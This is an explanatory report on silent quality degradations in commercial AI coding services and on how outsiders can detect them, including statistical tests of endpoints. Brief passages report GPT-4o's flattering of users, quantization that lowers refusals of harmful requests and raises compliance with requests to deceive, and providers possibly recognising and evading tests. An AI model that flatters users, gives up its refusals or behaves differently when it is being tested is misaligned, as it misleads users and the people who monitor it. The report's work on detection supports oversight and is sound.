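The dates match less well. The lower default effort came on March 4, after most of the measured decline. It may not have affected this team. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, Laurenzo replied to Cherny that the team had been using maximum effort for some time without any benefit. The deletion fault began on March 26, so it could explain only the last few days of the data. The length limit came two weeks after the data ended.

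A more likely explanation for the February decline is adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn. Cherny wrote that it became the default on February 9 and generally worked better than a fixed allowance. He then read five sessions that users had submitted and found that the model had done no thinking on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. These sessions had used high effort throughout, so the lower default effort did not cause the errors.

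Five sessions from people who were already unhappy can't show how common the problem was. One user reported a huge improvement after turning adaptive thinking off, but another still got poor results. The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so the largest decline in the audit has no official explanation.

### Weak points in the audit

The decline may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the baseline rests on little data. Vanik writes that Claude had deleted his January logs. Judging from the percentages, the first period contained fewer than 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two. Files read per edit also fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, before adaptive thinking arrived, so the ratio probably depends heavily on the work. Someone exploring unfamiliar code reads more files per edit than someone finishing a feature.

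The team's work also changed. It ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then expanded in early March to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. Measuring rates per tool call corrects for the larger volume but not for a different mix of tasks.

Other figures in the audit are even weaker. Vanik wrote a script that kept the model from quitting early when the model used phrases such as "good stopping point". The script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But Vanik added each phrase after an incident, and the audit does not say whether the script was running in February. The counts for the five categories of these cases also add up to only 149, not 173.

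The audit also reports that requests to the model rose 80-fold between February and March, while the number of user prompts hardly changed. It lists 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests for February. Every prompt needs at least one request, so either the February records must be incomplete or the two figures measure different things.

The evidence on busy hours is weak too. The audit concludes that the length of thinking had come to depend on server load, because the longest hourly median was 8.8 times the shortest, up from 2.6 times before March 8. But the longest median, at 1 a.m. Pacific time, came from only 13 blocks. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the ratio is 2.6 again. Thinking was also longer during working hours than in the evening and at night, the opposite of what users had suspected.

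Despite these weaknesses, the audit is good evidence that one team's experience got worse. Its measures of reading, self-correction and interruptions all moved in the same direction, and the submitted sessions gave independent evidence of too little thinking. However, it is poor evidence of how much worse Claude Code had become for everyone.

Measurements from other companies varied widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec found a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. She gives no details of the method beyond the kinds of data the firm tracked. Another security firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode compared models, so its results would not show a fault that existed only in Claude Code.

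### Complaints without a fault

Some users will see several failures in a day even when the model has not degraded. Suppose 100,000 people each give a model ten tasks a day, and it fails one task in ten at random. On any given day, about 1,300 of them will see at least four failures. Some of them will conclude that the model has changed and post about it, while people who had a good day have no reason to post.

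Users can also complain because their own work has become harder. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer wrote that he had produced more than 300,000 lines of code with Codex in August 2025 and could hardly fix a single bug a month later. Codex did have several small faults that autumn, but a program of that size is also much harder to change than a small one, and both could have contributed. Another user in the thread found that a later Codex model worked extremely well and suspected that the others were using it badly.

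If people complain after most releases, a surge of complaints is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose one release in five has a real fault, and complaints surge after 90% of the faulty releases and 60% of the sound ones. A surge then raises the probability of a fault only from 20% to 27%. No company has published the real rates. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2024 that such complaints were constant and that the models mostly did not change. That may have been true, but a company could just as easily say it during a real fault.

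Users can also complain more because a model's novelty has worn off. When people believed GPT-4 was getting worse in 2023, Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that they were noticing more of its flaws. He also complained about the lack of release notes, which made it hard to check whether the model had changed.

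### The 2023 study of GPT-4

Much of that argument was about one study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to think step by step and then decide whether a number is prime.

The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model could get a perfect score by calling every number prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 non-prime numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called almost none of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that neither was better at mathematics.

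Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 would have scored only 50% if it had called every number prime.

The two results differ partly because the studies used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30 so that the models could not take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than nine in ten of those have a factor below 30. The March version could reject even numbers immediately but may still have been guessing about the harder ones.

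The June version had largely stopped writing out its steps, even when asked to, and the average answer length fell from 638 characters to four. When the March version wasn't asked to think step by step, it scored only 59.6%, so the missing steps probably account for most of the decline.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that changed behaviour is different from lost ability. A model that can still solve a problem, but only with a new prompt, has kept that ability. A silent degradation can still happen, because users whose old prompts have stopped working get worse answers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that changed behaviour and lost ability can feel much alike to users.

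The study gave no evidence for some users' belief that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, and OpenAI denied doing so. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes OpenAI's more careful statement of July 20, 2023, that most measures had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

### A repair without an explanation

Outsiders often can't tell whether complaints were justified, even after the company acts on them. On May 15, 2026, at 16:11 UTC, OpenAI announced that it was investigating reports of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users". Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of the status entry, shows that OpenAI applied a "mitigation" within about eight hours and declared a full recovery at 00:15 on May 17. The entry lists the incident as minor.

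The entry omits what went wrong, when it began, how many users it affected and what the mitigation was. The dates match the two unexplained Codex faults that OpenAI's Codex lead announced on social media that month, so the complaints probably had a real cause. But a user who had a bad session on May 14 can't tell whether the fault caused it, and a user whose sessions were still bad on May 18 can't tell whether the repair was incomplete.

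### Faults that produce few complaints

Some faults affect too few people for their complaints to stand out, like the missing library paths in Codex. Other faults please users, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which many people in OpenAI's A/B test liked. Automation can also hide a fault. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person can correct a bad answer in conversation, but in an automated chain of tasks it may go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

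Users are particularly unlikely to report a loss of safety. Someone who asks for a recipe never finds out that the model would now also explain how to make a weapon, and someone who wants those instructions has no reason to complain about getting them. Complaints might even fall when a model refuses less often, because people dislike having harmless requests refused.

Such a loss could happen through quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the quality score stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The table shows four of the nine. GPTQ and AWQ are common methods of compressing weights to four bits.

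| Model | Method | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 points | −20.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 points | −15.9 points |

This problem affected seven of the 11 models compressed with GPTQ or AWQ, but none of the 22 compressed to between four and eight bits in GGUF, another popular format.

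The quality score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so it is only a rough guide to what users would notice. A rise of eight points suggests the answers had changed considerably, and some users might have noticed a difference. All the models were small, with at most about seven billion weights, and larger models may lose less quality.

A model's honesty can degrade in the same way. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that a model compressed to four bits complied with more requests to deceive while still following instructions coherently. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which compression removed safety training even though the models still scored well on a standard measure of text prediction. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can also make a model refuse more often, and that moderate four-bit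 compression has sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

There is some evidence of unnoticed changes in a commercial service. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This may have been an ordinary update, since OpenAI can switch such a name to a newer version of the model, but a customer who saw only the name would not have known about it.

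None of this shows that the incidents at Anthropic or OpenAI weakened refusals, and neither company has attributed any of them to compressed weights. But a lack of complaints about safety would not be evidence that safety was unaffected. Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem discusses intelligence, memory and coding quality but does not report whether refusals or honesty changed.

### How the companies answered

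In April 2026, some Claude Code users said that Anthropic had "gaslit" them. Nolan reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, complained that the Claude Code team's responses had led people to question the quality of their own work. In 2023, some ChatGPT users had made the same accusation when OpenAI denied weakening GPT-4.

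Users were especially angry that Anthropic closed Laurenzo's complaint as "completed" within about a day of the first press coverage. When Cherny then reported on Hacker News that the model was sometimes not thinking at all, several people asked why the complaint was still closed. Another user defended him, pointing out that he had written the two replies five hours apart and received new evidence in between.

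That is a fair defence of Cherny, who had named real changes, explained how to reverse them and read the sessions people sent him, but it doesn't justify closing the complaint. Anthropic had been investigating since early March, and the deletion fault was still active. Users could reasonably take "completed" to mean that the company had finished investigating.

The criticism that Anthropic gave a partial explanation too confidently is more accurate than the charge of gaslighting, which normally implies deceit. There is no evidence that anyone at the company knew about the deletion fault and denied it, and the company had trouble reproducing the fault. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and told Nolan that its postmortem had documented the causes "in full". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, which Cherny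 had said his team was investigating.

Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on April 23, the day it published the postmortem. After the faults of 2025, some customers had complained that they received no credits. The reset was a sensible remedy for the deletion fault, which Anthropic believed had used up people's limits too quickly. It was most useful to subscribers who had just reached a limit and of little use to those whose limit was about to renew. It did not make up for lost working time, and people who had already cancelled got nothing.

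## Ways to detect a degradation without waiting for complaints

Anthropic and OpenAI can inspect their own servers, code and prompts for faults. Customers and researchers usually see only the models' answers, but they can run statistical tests on those answers.

### Remedies inside the companies

After their incidents, both companies announced new precautions. The table matches the main ones to the faults they might have caught or prevented.

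| Precaution | Announced | Fault it addresses | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous evaluations on the live system | Anthropic, Sep 2025 | Routing fault | A rare fault barely changes the score |
| Tests for unexpected characters | Anthropic, Sep 2025 | Stray characters | Wrong words in the right script pass |
| Exact top-k | Anthropic, Sep 2025 | Lost top token | Removes only this cause |
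| Removing system prompt lines one at a time | Anthropic, Apr 2026 | Length limit | Misses harm that two lines both cause |
| Gradual release with a waiting period | Anthropic, Apr 2026 | Length limit, deleted reasoning | Engineers must first see that a change is risky |
| More staff on the public build | Anthropic, Apr 2026 | Deleted reasoning | A display change hid the fault there too |
| Sycophancy evaluations | OpenAI, May 2025 | Flattering GPT-4o | Cover only a known trait |
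| Behaviour concerns can block a launch | OpenAI, May 2025 | Flattering GPT-4o | Someone must overrule good test results |

Exact top-k prevents a fault instead of detecting it. During its investigation, Anthropic found that exact top-k no longer had a prohibitive performance penalty, and it accepted a slight loss of efficiency to use it. If the company had measured the penalty again earlier, it might have avoided the fault.

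Removing prompt lines one at a time shows what each line contributes, but it can miss the effect of lines that overlap. Suppose a system prompt contains both "keep text under 25 words" and "be as brief as possible", and either line alone makes the model write worse code. Removing one changes nothing because the other still makes the code worse, so engineers would have to remove both to see the effect.

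A gradual release gives engineers a comparison group. If 5% of users get a change on Monday and the rest get it on Thursday, engineers can compare complaints and test scores between the two groups over the same three days. If everyone gets the change at once, engineers can only compare results from before and after the release, and other events may have affected those results. The wait also gives slow faults time to appear. The deletion fault did no harm until a user had left a session idle for an hour and then sent two messages, so a quick release could have reached everyone before the first symptom appeared.

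Anthropic's promise of gradual releases covers only changes that "could trade off against intelligence". Lowering the default effort clearly qualifies. But Anthropic's engineers saw the deletion of old reasoning as an efficiency improvement and the load-balancing change of August 29, 2025, as routine, so they might not have released either one gradually even under this promise.

### What became of the promises

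In September 2025 Anthropic promised to run live evaluations, but the quality of Claude Code still declined the following spring. The company may have kept this promise, because the three spring faults arose in the harness, and a test that sends questions straight to the servers would bypass it. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it had immediately been able to confirm that its API and inference layer, the servers that run the model, were unaffected. It therefore presumably had a reliable way to check them, but it did not describe the method or mention the earlier promise.

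The April remedies apply mostly to the harness, while the September ones applied mostly to the servers. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It has also told its engineers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for, which would have kept the length limit meant for Opus 4.7 from affecting Opus 4.6 users.

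OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes one. The new fast model's sycophancy score was about a third of GPT-4o's. The promise that bad behaviour can block a launch is harder to check, because companies rarely announce models they decided not to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 despite its goblin habit, but that habit was harmless.

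OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle model updates and explain their known limitations. This promise did not cover repairs, such as the two unexplained Codex fixes of May 2026.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and compare its answers with those of a commercial service offering the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution, so nobody has to judge whether the answers are correct.

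The test has five steps:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Collect around ten answers to each from the trusted copy and ten from the service, using the same settings.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The similarity of a pair is the number of positions at which both answers have the same token.
3. Calculate the average similarity within the trusted copy's answers (S_PP), within the service's answers (S_QQ) and between the two sets (S_PQ).
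4. Calculate the distance D = S_PP + S_QQ − 2 × S_PQ. If both sets come from the same distribution, an answer is on average as similar to the other set as to its own, and D is close to zero.
5. Mix the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate D again. Repeat this many times. If random sets almost never produce a distance as large as the real one, the service probably differs from the trusted copy.

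Suppose the prompt is "The cat" and each side gives three answers.

| Trusted copy | Service |
|---|---|
| sat on the mat | sat on a chair |
| sat on the rug | sat on a bed |
| lay on the mat | lay on a chair |

The average similarity, as a share of the four positions, is 0.67 within each column and 0.39 between the columns, so D is 0.67 + 0.67 − 2 × 0.39, or 0.56. Six answers can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and the real division gives the largest distance. Chance alone would produce this result one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that the service differs. The same pattern across hundreds of answers would be very strong evidence, even though the service's answers are just as good.

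Gao and colleagues tried the test on models with compressed weights and on models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could also detect a small amount of extra training on code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

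"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints (addresses where providers offer a particular model) that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them differed from Meta's version about as much as another company's model would.

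Together AI's endpoints passed every test, although the company had disclosed that it used compression. The paper declares that co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, but Gao and colleagues did not share the research with any provider before publication. The result may simply mean that the test can miss mild compression.

A large distance between two versions does not necessarily mean that one gives worse answers. On a set of programming problems, distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. Two versions that both failed most of the problems could still be far apart because they failed in different ways.

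*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the method less reliable. For compressed versions of smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. Copies of the same model could also differ widely when they ran on different software. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the provider is cheating.

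### Closed models have no public reference

Outsiders can't run a trusted copy of Claude or GPT. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that customers of such models can only compare a service's current answers with its past ones. This comparison can reveal a change, but not a fault that was present from the start, such as the broken router on GPT-5's launch day.

A provider could instead prove that it used the right model. *From Models to Services* describes zkLLM, which produces cryptographic proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights but can take nearly 15 minutes per proof. TOPLOC records compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which lets a checker detect a change to the model, prompt or number format. Both systems need the provider's cooperation and would do little to catch accidents outside the part they check. During the deletion fault, for example, the right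 model correctly processed a history from which Claude Code had removed the reasoning.

### Tests cheap enough to run every hour

Some services return each token with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, which contain much more information than the token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log probabilities. They average the values for each candidate to reduce the ordinary variation from rounding, then compare the averages with those from an earlier period.

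They used 290 slightly altered copies of five open models to compare this method with model equality testing and a multiple-choice algebra test. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
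| Algebra test | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

These alterations were deliberately tiny, sometimes a single step of extra training, so the scores don't show how well each method would detect a fault that users notice.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

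All but three of the changes involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. This is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI constantly alters models behind fixed names in its API, but the evidence doesn't cover ChatGPT or Codex. Anthropic was not among the ten providers, so the project could not have detected the Claude faults of August 2025.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the output tokens, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. These ties make the output of healthy servers vary, but at a low temperature they also make it extremely sensitive to small changes in the model.

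When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small change to the model is easier to detect at a low temperature, because softmax divides the scores by the temperature. Suppose the scores are equal, so the server chooses each token half the time, and a change to the model raises one score by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 52.5%, and a tester would need thousands of answers to notice. At 0.01, its share rises above 99.99%, and a few answers are enough to show that the other token has practically disappeared.

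To find suitable prompts, the researchers send many very short ones three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints. In laboratory tests, sending five of these prompts three times each achieved a detection score of 0.9. Running this check hourly for a year costs $2.20.

They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when the company redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a newer one with twice as many weights. Customers who had built software around the old model's behavior may have had problems, but the new model's answers could easily have been better.

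*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a public monitoring service that sends 800 short requests per check, typically every few hours. In controlled trials, the service detected a new model, new serving software and compressed weights at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

In December 2025, the service flagged a change in a Kimi model hosted by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. This is good evidence that the method can detect changes in infrastructure, but it doesn't show that the answers got worse. The month before, another provider, DeepInfra, had set off an alarm at almost every check, while the model's creator, Moonshot AI, had set off none. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over different kinds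 of hardware, in which case the alarms reflected constant variation rather than a particular event.

### Checks on resellers and hosting companies

Many customers reach closed models through relays, companies that resell access to several models. Outsiders can test a relay by comparing it with the model owner's official service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by asking models to make simple choices, such as picking a random number from a list. Models pick some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models.

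The test uses five such questions and 250 requests, and costs less than five cents. It had high detection rates when one of 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was swapped for another. But for some models, it also flagged small changes to the settings.

Detecting a compressed version of the right model is harder. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that detection depends on the questions asked and the model tested. Comparing a relay with the official service can't reveal a fault in the official service, because its faulty answers are the reference.

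Companies that release open-weight models can give hosting companies a more reliable reference to test against. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these scores to incorrect sampling settings, but also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other providers' services. Moonshot therefore published a set of checks called the Kimi Vendor Verifier.

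The checks start with settings such as temperature and top-p. Long mathematics problems then reveal cache faults and compression damage that short questions can miss. Other tests cover images, tool use and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it is too slow for hourly monitoring. But it measures whether the model can still perform its tasks, which a test for any difference in output does not.

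vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to run Kimi K2 with vLLM's serving software. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls in the checks without a single formatting error, but the first attempt with vLLM was "broken". An ordinary user might have concluded that Kimi K2 was bad at using tools.

### Daily benchmarks

MarginLab publishes a daily test of Claude Code on 50 programming tasks. The test runs the Claude Code program itself, so it can detect faults in the harness that a test of the API would miss. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, one day's score has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to count as significant. A week of results lowers the threshold to 4.8 points, and four weeks lower it to 2.3.

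A tracker of this size would have had mixed success with the faults of spring 2026. The lower default effort lasted 34 days, or 1,700 tasks, enough to reveal a drop of a little over two points if the tracker used the default setting. The length limit lasted four days, so the tracker could have detected only a drop of around seven points or more, and Anthropic measured a drop of 3% on its own test. The deletion fault would not have affected the score unless the tracker left its sessions idle for an hour.

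Larger samples cost more. DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

### Faults and providers that escape outside tests

An hourly test can easily miss a rare problem like the routing fault. Suppose sticky routing sends each check to one randomly chosen server and keeps it there. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, an hourly check would have reached one about once every five days, and a tester would probably have dismissed a single odd result as noise. At the 16% peak, about four checks a day would have reached a wrong server, and that many odd results would be much harder to dismiss. Even then, the test would have detected the fault only if it changed the answers to the test's prompts.

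A dishonest provider could also recognise a test and send it to the right model, since requests for a single token in reply to "x" are easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would be risky, because being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Providers can also make testing more expensive without meaning to deceive anyone. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

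Evasion is mainly a concern when a company is suspected of secretly throttling a model, because a company that doesn't know about a fault has no reason to hide it from testers. Ordinary variation is a more common obstacle, and testers have to choose between missing small changes and raising many false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial endpoints using a threshold 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level, which is so strict that they probably missed some real changes.

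### How much AI models can help

Opus 4.7, unlike Opus 4.6, found the deletion fault when Anthropic had it review the code afterwards. This test was easier than real code review because engineers had already picked out the faulty changes. Anthropic is now letting its review tool read more code repositories for context and plans to offer the improved version to customers.

Claude can also find the cause of faults in the tests themselves. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes an evening when a colleague noticed that about 44 tests for a new service were not running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag that someone had turned on that morning. A test that doesn't run can't fail, so this kind of fault can remove a safeguard without setting off an alarm.

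Palcuie describes a method that might have helped Anthropic connect the surge of complaints on August 29, 2025, to that day's load-balancing change. His team keeps a selective record of major changes across the company. When an incident begins, engineers give Claude the start time, and it searches the record for software releases and new settings that might have caused the incident. Claude tends to name a root cause too soon, so he treats its findings as possible causes.

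He has the same reservation about letting Claude write postmortems. Claude is good at assembling a timeline from chat messages and meeting transcripts, but it tends to settle on one cause when there were several, and it lacks the unwritten history of a system. His team tells Claude to mark any passage it is unsure about, and a person has to resolve these before the document becomes official.

Palcuie gave this talk in March 2026, and models have improved since. He said Claude could not replace on-call engineers, although he thought this might change. He also worried that engineers who leave easy incidents to Claude would be less prepared for hard ones.

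AI also increases the amount of code engineers have to check. Claude wrote the first version of new software for handling requests to Anthropic's API in about a week, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). Testing and human review then took months. A subtle mistake in this software could affect many customers at once, whatever model they use.
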